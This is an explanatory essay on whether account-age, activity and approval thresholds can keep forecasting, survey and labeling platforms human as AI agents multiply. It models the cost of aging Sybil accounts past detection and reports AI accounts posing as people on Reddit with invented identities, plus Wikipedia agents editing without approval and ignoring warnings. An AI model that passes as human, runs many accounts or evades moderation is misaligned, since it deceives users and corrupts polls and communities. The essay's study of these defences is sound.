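# Can reputation thresholds keep forecasting and polling platforms human as AI agents multiply?

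## What is a reputation threshold, and what is it meant to keep out?

A reputation threshold is a rule that requires an online account to reach a certain age, amount of past activity or earned score before it may take part in something or have its entries counted. Site operators adopted such rules against spammers, trolls and careless workers. As DiResta points out in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, for about thirty years people online could assume that a human was at the other end of most exchanges, and the reputation systems of that period rest on the same assumption. Software built on language models can now open an account, wait, and do good work. This matters a great deal to the three kinds of platform that combine many people's entries into a single figure, an aggregate, on which others rely.

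### What the platforms collect

Forecasting sites collect members' estimates of how likely future events are. On Metaculus, one of the best known, members enter a percentage for questions such as whether Brent crude oil would top $140 a barrel before May 2022. When the outcome is known, the site scores every forecast, and a member's scores over many questions make up a track record. The figure most visitors look at is the Community Prediction, a median of members' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In Metaculus's example, Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. Cedar joins the next day with 20%, and it falls to 60%. When Bailey later withdraws, only 80% and 20% remain, and it falls to 50%. Using a median limits the effect of one extreme forecast. If Cedar had said 1%, the median of the three forecasts would still have been 60%, while the mean would have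 dropped from 53% to 47%. Good Judgment Open's consensus graph instead displays the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts and displayed their median before August 2022, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

An online survey asks people about themselves, such as what they think, remember, buy or fear. The company running it usually keeps a panel of registered people whom it invites to one survey after another. The combined result is most often a percentage, such as the share of respondents who worry a great deal about the environment. Prolific, which recruits participants for researchers, runs such a panel.

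A labeling marketplace pays people by the piece for small judgments. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, paid workers a few cents at a time to tag images, transcribe audio or answer surveys. Buyers commonly give the same item to several workers and keep the majority label, so if three of five workers mark a comment as offensive, the dataset lists it as offensive. Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026, but its rules remain the best-documented example of their kind. The work has moved to newer firms, including Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). One pool of people may therefore answer a political survey and rate chatbot replies on the same day.

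### Age, activity and earned score

Account age is the simplest thing to measure. Metaculus makes new members wait 12 hours after signing up before they can comment, a rule it says is meant to reduce spam. Prolific lets researchers limit a study to accounts that joined between two chosen dates, and it takes the join dates from its own logs, not from what participants report.

Prolific lets researchers filter participants by activity, measured as the number of previous submissions. Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* explains that the researcher can set a minimum, a maximum or both. The maximum exists because some researchers want people who have not already taken part in hundreds of experiments. Unlike most thresholds, it works against experienced accounts.

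The most common earned score is the approval rating, the share of an account's past submissions accepted by the people who commissioned them. Prolific lets researchers filter participants by this rating. *Find, filter, favorite* (Denison, 2023), a guide on Prolific's site to choosing participants for AI tasks, recommends an approval rating of 99% and at least 200 previous submissions. An account with exactly 200 submissions could meet that standard with at most two rejections.

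An approval percentage alone doesn't screen out new workers. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a reference page for Mechanical Turk developers, set the percentage at 100% for any worker with fewer than 100 submissions, since one early rejection would otherwise distort it. A buyer who required only 99% approval would therefore have let in every new account. Amazon's remedy was for buyers to require a minimum number of approved tasks as well.

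An approval is a customer's opinion, and a customer may approve bad work without reading it. Two other scores avoid this weakness by checking entries against correct answers. One uses gold questions, tasks whose answers the buyer already knows, which are mixed in with other tasks or set beforehand. Amazon's *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* showed buyers how to post such tasks, record each worker's score and admit only those at 80% or above. The other is a forecaster's track record, which compares forecasts with what happened. Metaculus employs a small group of Pro Forecasters for some projects and picks them largely on this basis. In July 2026 Metaculus stated that every one of them had at least 176 resolved questions, that the median was over 900, and that by its estimates each had ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the site. The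 requirement was previously lower, or at least described that way. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger* gave it as the top 2% of scores plus a year of experience.

A threshold can also decide how much an entry counts, without shutting anyone out. Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted each member by past performance, but retired it in November 2024. The weighting improved accuracy only slightly. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. The Community Prediction, which is still published, weights forecasts by how recent they are, so an unproven member's forecast moves it as much as a veteran's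 made at the same moment. On Metaculus, reputation decides who gets hired and who appears on leaderboards, but it has very little effect on whose forecasts count in the headline number.

### Good contributors and human contributors

All of these rules measure whether an account has behaved well, not whether a person runs it. For a long time the difference hardly mattered, because automated accounts behaved badly. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, last updated in March 2026, describes traditional survey bots as scripts that tend to give random, low-effort or nonsensical answers and are generally the easiest threat to detect. Filtering for quality therefore removed these bots along with careless humans.

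A strong forecasting record doesn't show that an entrant is human. In the autumn of 2025, an openly automated entrant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model competed against 539 people in the Metaculus Cup. It finished 23rd, in roughly the top 5%, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Among the 42 people who forecast most often, 23rd place was only about the middle.) A rule that admitted the best tenth of entrants would have let the bot in, while a rule that admitted only people would have excluded it whatever its score.

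Survey researchers have had to give up the same shortcut. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a paper in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, argues that online research relied for two decades on the idea that careful, coherent answers are good data, and that this no longer holds because autonomous agents can pass nearly all conventional quality checks. If so, a capable AI respondent may be expected to earn a high approval rating, which makes the rating weak evidence that a respondent is human.

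Testing whether a participant is human requires evidence other than a quality score. Prolific requires a government document and a matching live video selfie before anyone can take a study. It separately keeps quality scores, which rise and fall with researchers' approvals and rejections. An honest but very inattentive participant would pass the identity check and fail on quality.

### How AI takes part

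AI can enter these platforms in four ways, and reputation thresholds bear on them very unequally.

The most open kind of automated account is the declared bot, which its operator registers with the platform as automated. Metaculus leaves declared bots out of its aggregates by default, and its competition rules of June 2025 make them ineligible for prizes unless a contest allows them. But an operator who does not register the account as automated avoids these rules until somebody notices.

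For the other three, the clearest division comes from Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*. They wrote it against a 2025 paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood, which called language models a potential existential threat to online survey research, and they complain that the debate runs together things that have little in common. (The journal they sent it to rejected the reply. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.)

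Their first category is the AI-assisted participant, a real person who uses a language model to produce some or all of their answers, typically the written ones. Because the account and its history are real, rules about account age or activity don't screen this person out. The person's approval rating drops only if an earlier researcher noticed the AI use and rejected the work.

The next type is what they call simple agentic survey completion, in which a person gives a survey link to a software agent that fills in the survey. If the link is open to anyone, there may be no account and so no threshold to pass. If the link came through a panel, the good record belongs to the person who gave the agent the link.

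The last is an agent that has its own account in a managed panel and finds and completes surveys without human involvement, which makes it an AI-run account in the full sense. It is also the only one of the three that must build up its own reputation, which takes time and money. Rothschild and colleagues stress that a platform such as Prolific has many other defenses, including persistent identities, device checks and statistical searches for accounts that behave too much alike. They argue that Westwood's experiments, which showed an agent getting through a survey, did not test whether one could last in a panel. That is a fair point about the evidence, but it does not show that an agent would fail.

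Prolific says in its own document that AI assistance is the most common of these problems and that autonomous agents remain extremely rare on platforms with strong identity checks, though researchers dispute how much survey data now comes from AI. The problem is usually called contamination, meaning the share of counted entries that come from AI but are assumed to come from people. A declared bot that the platform leaves out of its aggregate does not add to contamination.

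### One operator, many accounts

A single undeclared AI-run account can do only limited damage to a median or a percentage. The greater worry is the Sybil attack, named after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder, in which one operator gains influence by controlling many accounts that pass for separate people. In the earlier example, Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. Ignoring recency weights, an operator who adds one account at 1% pulls the median from 60% to 40%. A second account brings it to 20%, and with four the median is 1%, whatever the three real people think. The classic analysis is Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on peer-to-peer computer networks. Systems on these networks guard against faulty machines by giving several machines the same job, but that protection fails if the several machines are secretly one. *The Sybil Attack* shows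 that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are spread and how well the participants coordinate.

A company that checks passports is the kind of authority Douceur had in mind. A reputation threshold doesn't certify anyone and only makes each extra identity harder to establish. DiResta uses the phrase "Sybil collapse" for what happens when one person can run a thousand convincing agents and any system that treats accounts as a count of people starts to break. Metaculus allows one entry per person in its contests and disqualifies anyone who uses several identities to get around the limit, but that rule is much harder to enforce than to write.

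### Polls measure people, forecasts measure the world

Whether an AI entry does harm depends on what the platform is trying to find out. In explaining why it is not a polling site, Metaculus says that an opinion poll often has "no single 'right answer'", and gives the example of a Gallup question about how worried people are about the environment. A forecasting question eventually has an answer that is the same for everyone.

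Suppose a poll gathers 1,000 responses, 900 from people and 100 from AI. Of the people, 360 (40%) say they worry a great deal, and 80 of the AI entries say the same. The poll reports 44%, and no later event will correct it. The 80 AI answers may be thoughtful and consistent, but they don't belong in the total because the poll is meant to count worried people. If 40 of the AI entries had reported worry instead, the percentage would have been right, but nobody could have known that without going back and asking the humans.

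A forecast of whether oil will top $140 is scored against the actual price, so an AI's forecast of 3% gets the same score as a person's. Good AI forecasts may improve the aggregate, which is presumably why Metaculus lets human contestants use AI tools, provided the final submission reflects their own decisions and understanding. On a survey, the same help would often count as contamination.

Forecasting sites still have reasons to care whether their accounts are human. Metaculus says crowds are accurate because individual biases tend to cancel out, provided the whole group isn't biased in the same way. Fifty accounts running on one model may well share its mistakes, and the median would then count one opinion fifty times. Some forecasting projects also aim to measure how well people forecast. Every quarter since 2024, Metaculus has compared AI bots with its community and its Pro Forecasters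 on the same questions. If the community included undeclared AI-run accounts, Metaculus would partly be comparing AI with AI.

Some labeling tasks have answers that can be checked, others ask for people's preferences, and a single job can include both. Whether a photograph contains a stop sign is a fact, so a gold question, one whose answer is already known, can check the work of a human or an AI. Asking which of two chatbot replies people prefer, or whether a joke offends them, is closer to running a poll with a very small sample. A gold question can establish that a worker is paying attention to such a task, but the buyer has no answer key for the preference itself and so needs the worker to be a person.

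## What does it cost to age an AI-run account past a threshold?

An operator who wants many AI-run accounts to pass as established members has to register each one, keep it in good standing until it meets the threshold, and replace any the platform catches. A threshold keeps operators out only if this costs more than the accounts are worth to them. Researchers worked out much of the relevant theory between 2001 and 2005, and it helps show which of these costs grow with the number of accounts.

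### Tests that one operator can pass many times

Two of the proofs behind Douceur's result on Sybil attacks apply closely to reputation thresholds. If a system can't check who is behind an account, its only direct way to find out whether two accounts belong to different parties is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone. One of Douceur's examples is a computational puzzle with a time limit, which every account must solve. The puzzle can't be harder than the weakest honest participant can manage, so the number of false accounts an operator can maintain depends on how much more computing power the operator has than that participant. An operator with a machine a hundred times as powerful can maintain a hundred accounts.

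Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. If the system tests accounts one after another, an operator with one ordinary machine can solve the puzzles in turn and pass as any number of people.

A requirement of 200 completed surveys, the figure in Denison's guide for Prolific users, resembles one of these puzzles, except that it tests a person's time and attention. If a survey takes ten minutes, 200 surveys take about 33 hours. Doing this by hand for a hundred accounts would take about 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. With software, one operator can run a hundred copies at once. Account age is an even weaker test, because waiting takes no work and ten thousand accounts can age at the same time.

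### The dues newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a related problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, in which people with a bad reputation can return under a new name. In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs each round and choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

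When names are permanent, members can punish a cheat in the next round, so no one gains by cheating and everyone cooperates. When new names are free, a cheat can take 2 points instead of the 1 point for cooperating, then register again and return as a newcomer. The community can stop this if, for a while, all newcomers cooperate even though established members sometimes cheat them, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. If members typically stay for many rounds, established members have to cheat newcomers about half the time. A cheat gains 1 extra point but, on returning as a newcomer, has a one-half probability of losing 2 points (getting −1 instead of 1), so the gain and the expected loss cancel out.

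Honest newcomers bear this burden too. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than imposing it on all newcomers. If new members replace a tenth of the community each round, the average member gets at most about 95% of what full cooperation would give.

A probation period or a minimum number of submissions deters people who would have to meet the requirement again after every offense. It does much less against an operator who behaves well throughout, meets it once per account, and thinks each account is worth the effort.

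An entry fee has a different weakness: a fee high enough to deter wealthy members can shut out poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money matters a hundred times less to wealthy members than to poor ones, so cancelling a gain of 1 point for a wealthy member takes a fee of 100 units. A poor member would lose 100 points by paying it and could expect only about 10 points from an entire stay. A well-funded operator and a student who takes surveys for pocket money differ in much the same way. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary give each person only one identifier per community. This brings back the central authority, which, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, has to rely in practice on manual or in-person checks that may be costly.

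### Reputation that accounts give one another

On some sites, members build one another's standing through upvotes, ratings or invitations. Another of Douceur's proofs covers the simplest case. If a site admits anyone whom five members vouch for, an operator with five accounts there can use them to vouch for as many more as they like.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved more generally that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabeling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged, so that only the pattern of ratings matters. For example, a site might have twenty members, with Ana scoring highest and Omar scoring poorly. If Omar registers twenty new accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the real twenty do, one of the new accounts will have the same place in the pattern as Ana. Under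 a symmetric function, that account must also get Ana's score. Omar then controls an account that ties for first place, even though no real member has rated it.

A site can avoid this by counting trust only when it flows outward from an account the site already trusts. Omar's copies then get none, because nobody in the real network has rated them. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores of this kind are Sybil-proof. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later proposed requirements for stronger resistance, and Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, designed a system with a provable guarantee of correctness under very pessimistic assumptions.

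These results deal with fake praise, but an AI-run account can earn real praise by doing good work. Most of the scores that matter on forecasting, survey and labeling platforms also come from customer approvals, gold questions with known answers, or the outcomes of forecast events, rather than from other members. As long as the platform controls who can become a customer, an operator can't raise these scores just by opening more accounts, because each account has to earn its own.

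### A cost model

The cost depends on four quantities:

- F is the entry cost, meaning everything the operator spends to get one account registered.
- u is the monthly upkeep of one account, such as model fees and an internet connection.
- h is the chance that the platform removes a given account in a given month.
- T is the number of months an account needs to meet the threshold.

Suppose an operator opens 1,000 accounts, paying 1,000 × F. In the first month the upkeep is 1,000 × u. By the end of that month the platform has removed a share h of the accounts, so the upkeep in the second month is 1,000 × (1 − h) × u, and so on. After T months, 1,000 × (1 − h)^T accounts are left. Dividing everything spent by the number of survivors gives

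cost per surviving account = [F + u × (1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^(T − 1))] / (1 − h)^T

If upkeep is negligible, each surviving account costs F / (1 − h)^T. With a twelve-month wait and a 5% monthly chance of removal, 54% of accounts survive and each survivor costs 1.9 times F. At 20%, only 7% survive and each costs about 15 times F. The table shows this multiple for different waits.

| Monthly chance of removal | Accounts left after 12 months | Cost after 3 months | Cost after 12 months | Cost after 24 months |
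|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 × F | 1.0 × F | 1.0 × F |
| 1% | 89% | 1.0 × F | 1.1 × F | 1.3 × F |
| 5% | 54% | 1.2 × F | 1.9 × F | 3.4 × F |
| 10% | 28% | 1.4 × F | 3.5 × F | 12.5 × F |
| 20% | 7% | 2.0 × F | 14.6 × F | 212 × F |

In the top row, where the platform never removes anyone, an account that has waited two years costs the same as a new one, apart from upkeep. The operator loses time only once, because all the accounts age together. An operator who opens a new batch every month waits a year for the first aged batch and then gets one every month.

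Waiting periods still help, because they give the platform more time to catch accounts. Doubling the wait has almost the same effect as doubling the removal rate. A 5% monthly removal rate over 24 months multiplies the cost by 3.4, and a 10% rate over 12 months multiplies it by 3.5. How much a wait helps therefore depends on how well the platform detects these accounts. Metaculus's 12-hour wait before new members can comment may stop impatient spammers, but it gives moderators very little time to notice anything else.

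Both measures also exclude honest people. A two-year wait keeps out every real person who joined last year. If a stricter search wrongly removes 1% of honest members each month, 11% of them will be gone within a year.

### What accounts sell for

The market for text-message verification supplies a figure for F in the model. Most large platforms text a code to anyone who registers, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell the use of a phone number to receive it. University of Cambridge researchers track these prices daily in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers more than 500 platforms and, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the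 United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply. It also gives averages by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. The index's *Methodology* gives a higher typical price of around 50 cents. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, told reporters that the costs are "absolutely trivial" (The Jerusalem Post).

When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At $0.26 an attempt, a buyer charged for failures would spend about $1.24 per working account with the first vendor and $0.29 with the second. Some platforms also ban the internet address behind a failed registration, which adds to the cost. Prices may have changed since the study. By September 2025, a new Russian law had led vendors to stop selling verifications for Russian numbers. In October,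 authorities shut down a SIM-farm network that had supported more than 49 million fake accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide*.

An operator who doesn't want to wait can buy an already aged account. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157 overall, but $14 for Facebook, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. Of the accounts whose profiles they could inspect, more than 70% were less than three and a half years old. Many had tens of thousands of followers, so the higher prices probably reflect audience more than age.

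These are asking prices, and some are unrealistic. In Beluri and colleagues' data, 345 accounts priced above $20,000 made up more than half of the total value. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 listings on a single marketplace, Fameswap, with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. The 1,590 sales that disclosed an amount totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Many other sales are private, so the true total is unknown.

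The price gap between new and aged accounts gives a rough check on the model. A phone verification for X costs about $0.10, and the median X account for sale costs $17, or 170 times as much. If removals during a one-year wait explained the whole gap, X would be removing about 35% of such accounts every month. The true rate is probably much lower, since the $17 also covers followers and the seller's work and profit.

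A phone number isn't enough to join survey panels that check identity documents. For these panels, the nearest available price may be what it costs to hire a real person to open an account. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents hire people. Of 303 jobs listed there on 20 February 2026, they classed eight as credential and account fraud, with a median offer of $13 per worker. At that price, 100 accounts would cost up to $1,300. The sample is very small, and these are offers, not completed deals.

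With F at $13 and no upkeep, an account that survives a year costs $24 if 5% of accounts are removed each month and $189 if 20% are. Upkeep of $1 a month raises these costs to $41 and $257, partly because the operator also pays upkeep on accounts that are removed before the year ends.

### Accounts that earn while they wait

So far the model includes the expense of the waiting period but no income from it. That may be about right for a forecasting site, where most members earn nothing, but survey panels and labeling marketplaces pay members from the start.

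Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, estimated that the study's AI agent could complete a typical survey for about $0.05 in model fees, while a standard survey pays $1.50. At those rates, 100 approved surveys cost $5 and bring in $150. The 200 submissions in Denison's guide would cost $10 and bring in $297, even after the two rejections that a 99% approval rating allows. These totals exclude the costs of registration, payouts and identity, but they clearly point towards a profit. Unlike Friedman and Resnick's newcomers, who pay for their reputation, newcomers to a panel are paid while they build one.

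If an account completes ten surveys a month, it brings in $15 and costs $0.50, so the upkeep u in the formula becomes an income of $14.50. F is again $13. At 5% monthly removal, the average account earns for 9.2 months of the year and makes about $120 after the entry cost. At 20%, it lasts 4.7 months and makes about $55. Only 7% of the accounts then reach the threshold, but the operator still profits on the other 93% as a group. With no removals, an account would make $161 over the year. Removing 20% of accounts a month multiplied the cost of a survivor nearly fifteenfold when the accounts earned nothing, but here it cuts the profit by only about two thirds.

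If the panel paid nothing until an account had lasted a year, the average account would lose the operator about $3 at a 20% removal rate but still make about $80 at 5%. Few honest people would wait a year to be paid, so a panel could only withhold pay for a much shorter time.

### What the model leaves out

An account may not be able to complete ten surveys a month. Panels invite members to particular surveys, most surveys admit only certain kinds of people, and a panel can limit how many surveys each member takes. Westwood acknowledges that someone trying to bias a poll would have to create accounts and have the panel select them. If an account completes only two surveys a month, its operator makes about $14 a year at 5% removal and roughly breaks even at 20%. The account would need more than four years to reach 100 surveys, as would an honest member who got as few invitations.

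The model also treats removals as independent. In practice, one discovery can lead investigators to other accounts with the same device, address or habits, so h is likely to rise with the number of accounts an operator runs. If h were 5% for someone with ten accounts and 20% for someone with a thousand, the large operator would pay nearly eight times as much for each account that survived a year. Payouts create similar links, because the money has to end up somewhere and a platform can limit how many accounts pay into one destination.

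Identity checks raise F, perhaps far above $13. Westwood lists other things researchers should ask panels about, including how often they recheck identities and whether members start surveys from where they registered. Each could raise F, u or h, and the $0.05 includes none of them.

This estimate leaves out some factors that help the operator. The $0.05 is what a commercial model costs, and Westwood notes that the marginal cost approaches zero for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Someone who wants to shift a poll, and not just collect the fees, doesn't need to make a profit and might find $189 per account cheap.

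The largest gap is the value of h for survey panels, which none of these studies, including Westwood's, measured. Some indirect evidence comes from social media, where NATO StratCom COE buys fake engagement each year to see whether platforms detect and remove it. Its sixth test found that such services were still widely available. Panels know far more about their members than social networks do, so they may well catch more fake accounts. A panel could measure h by enrolling a few hundred AI-run accounts of its own, without telling the staff who look for them, and counting how many were left each month.

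## Have AI-run accounts earned standing on open platforms?

Reddit is a discussion site where anyone can open an account and join topic communities called subreddits. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 accounts that posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a subreddit of almost four million users. Reddit's filters caught 21 of the accounts. We know the total only because the researchers disclosed it.

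### How the Zurich accounts worked

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply shifts the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta", and a member's deltas add up to a score. Members also earn karma, Reddit's general measure of reputation, when other users upvote their comments.

The researchers, who stayed anonymous, described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software picked new posts and assigned each at random to one of three treatments. In the "generic" treatment, language models from 2024 saw only the post. In the "personalized" treatment, they also saw another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" treatment, a model trained on past delta-winning comments wrote the reply. The software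 produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model chose which one to post by comparing them in a knockout tournament.

A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content before it appeared, so these accounts were not strictly AI-run. The draft calls them "semi-automated". The review may also have removed clumsy replies, so unsupervised accounts might have done worse. On the other hand, the models dated from 2024, and much stronger ones have come out since.

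### What the accounts earned

By the end, the accounts had posted 1,783 comments and collected over 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted. The earlier draft puts their total karma at over 10,000, or about 300 per account. An account with 300 karma would meet a subreddit's 100-karma minimum.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) puts the publicly reported deltas at 6 to 12 per account. That range can't cover all 34 accounts, since even six each would make 204, so it probably describes the 13 that survived. The draft defines experts as active members who had already won at least 30 deltas. An account that won 12 in four months would need ten months at that rate to reach 30.

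The draft also reports that personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for people. But these rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had replied to, because the researchers dropped every post that its author or a moderator later deleted. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the study had no controls for bots or trolls, so some of the posters may have been AI too. These are good reasons to doubt the persuasion rates, but they matter less for reputation, because a delta or an upvote raises an account's score whoever gives it.

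Much of this standing rested on invented identities. Jaidka and Ahmed examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor. Upvotes don't verify such claims. As a group, the comments differed from human ones: they appealed to authority more often, were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on experience. But Jaidka and Ahmed could make that comparison only because they already knew which accounts were the researchers'.

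### How the experiment came to light

The researchers wrote to the subreddit's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, because their ethics approval included a disclosure step. The moderators told the community on 26 April in a statement that the AI Incident Database preserves as *META* (2025). They listed 13 accounts that were still active and said Reddit had already removed the others. The subreddit bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission.

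Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company hadn't known about the experiment either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. But a spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Both statements can be true, because automated spam filters had "shadowbanned" 21 accounts, hiding their comments from other users, and could have caught each one separately without anyone at Reddit realizing that a single team ran them all. Reddit banned the remaining accounts after the disclosure.

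The draft states that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the subreddit's Rule 3 restricts such accusations, and some members may have suspected AI without saying so. The moderators had to explain in their statement that members could discuss the fake accounts there without breaking the rule.

The experiment also gives a rough value for h, the monthly chance of removal in the cost model. Of the 34 accounts, 13 remained after four months. If all 34 started together and Reddit removed them at a steady rate, about 21% disappeared each month. At that rate, an account that lasts a year costs about 18 times as much as a new one.

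That figure could be too high or too low. If the researchers opened some accounts late to replace lost ones, those accounts had less time to get caught, and the true rate was higher. If they registered the accounts long before November, the true rate was lower. The accounts were also busy, averaging 52 comments each, and an account that only waits gives a filter less to detect. The sample is also small, so chance matters. Even if each removal was independent of the others, catching 21 of 34 accounts is compatible with a long-run catch rate from about 45% to 76%.

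### Wikipedia's thresholds

Many subreddits hold back posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma. The Zurich draft mentions no such barrier. The experiment therefore shows accounts earning the kind of score these rules require, but not passing a particular rule.

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, but according to its user access levels page, the software automatically grants further rights once an account reaches a certain age and number of edits. An account becomes "autoconfirmed" after more than four days and ten edits, and "extended confirmed" after 30 days and 500 edits, according to the help page *Transwiki importers*. These levels let an account create articles directly and edit pages that are closed to newcomers. Making 500 edits in 30 days takes about 17 a day, which software could do easily, and the count doesn't depend on the quality of the edits.

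In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The account was run by an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that it wrote several new articles, including ones on constitutional AI and scalable oversight. The account had probably passed the first threshold by then, although newer accounts can also submit drafts for others to publish.

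It didn't last long enough to get close to the second. The volunteers who check new articles recognized the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then acknowledged on its user page that it was an AI, and an editor blocked the account. Wikipedia allows declared bots, but their operators must get approval first, and nobody had asked for it.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It went quiet, and Wikipedia blocked it too. People caught both accounts by reading the text. Wikipedia may be better able to catch such accounts than r/changemyview because its volunteers review every new article and keep a guide to the signs of AI writing.

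Sites with fewer readers have fared worse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, enough to bring 30 accounts up to Wikipedia's 500-edit threshold. Nothing suggests that they were trying to build reputation, but the episode shows that an edit count means little where nobody reads the edits.

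### Reddit's change of course in 2026

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a new policy called "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land (2026) describes its four parts. Declared bots get an [App] label. Reddit continues to remove harmful bots and is now publicizing its long-standing average of 100,000 accounts removed a day. It may ask accounts that behave suspiciously to confirm that a human is behind them, and may restrict those that fail. It is also making suspected bots easier to report. None of the four parts depends on an account's age or karma.

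Huffman said that human checks would be rare and would not become site-wide identity checks. Reddit wants a human behind each account but lets that person post AI-written text, though each subreddit can set stricter rules.

This policy would have been awkward to apply to the Zurich accounts, since a researcher was behind each of them. That researcher could have passed a human check 34 times, unless the check could also detect that it was the same person each time.

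Some moderators still see value in minimum account ages. In January 2025, when bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their posting histories, one moderator proposed limiting the setting to accounts at least a year old. The moderator's reason was "Increase the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms."

The cost model gives a rough estimate of what that rule would add, assuming a new account costs $0.26, the price of a US phone verification. At the Zurich removal rate, each account that survived the year would cost about $4.70, so a farm of 1,000 would cost $4,700. If Reddit removed only 1% of accounts a month, the farm would cost about $290. The higher cost might deter a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per post, but neither would stop someone who wanted thirty accounts to sway a debate.

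The moderator's rule has another advantage that the price doesn't reflect. It keeps every young account's history visible, and a suspicious history is some of the main evidence moderators and users have. The rule may therefore raise the removal rate as well as the waiting time.

Reddit's human checks could also burden honest users. If Reddit mistakes a real user for a bot, that user might have to provide a face scan or other proof. Several users said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks mandatory. One said she lost an Instagram account to a similar mistake and could not recover it even after sending in videos of herself.

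### The accounts nobody counts

Reddit's published figure of 100,000 accounts removed a day doesn't show how effective its enforcement is, because it leaves out the accounts Reddit missed. If Reddit catches 90% of bot accounts, about 11,000 a day get through, but if it catches half, 100,000 do.

The Zurich experiment is unusual because it also shows how many accounts the filters missed. For every 100 accounts they caught, about 62 survived, or anywhere from 30 to 120 once chance is taken into account. Applying that ratio to Reddit's daily total would be a mistake, because Reddit often removes bots before anyone sees their posts, which suggests that many are crude spam and much easier to catch than an account that argues well.

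Searching text for signs of AI doesn't solve the problem yet. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two detectors on 223,775 comments from 149 communities. One could reliably recognize only GPT-4o's comments, so it might miss accounts that ran on other models. It showed a 5.7% fall in machine-written comments in communities where people go for information, relative to other communities. The second detector showed no difference. But this comparison would show no change if AI comments had increased equally in both kinds of community.

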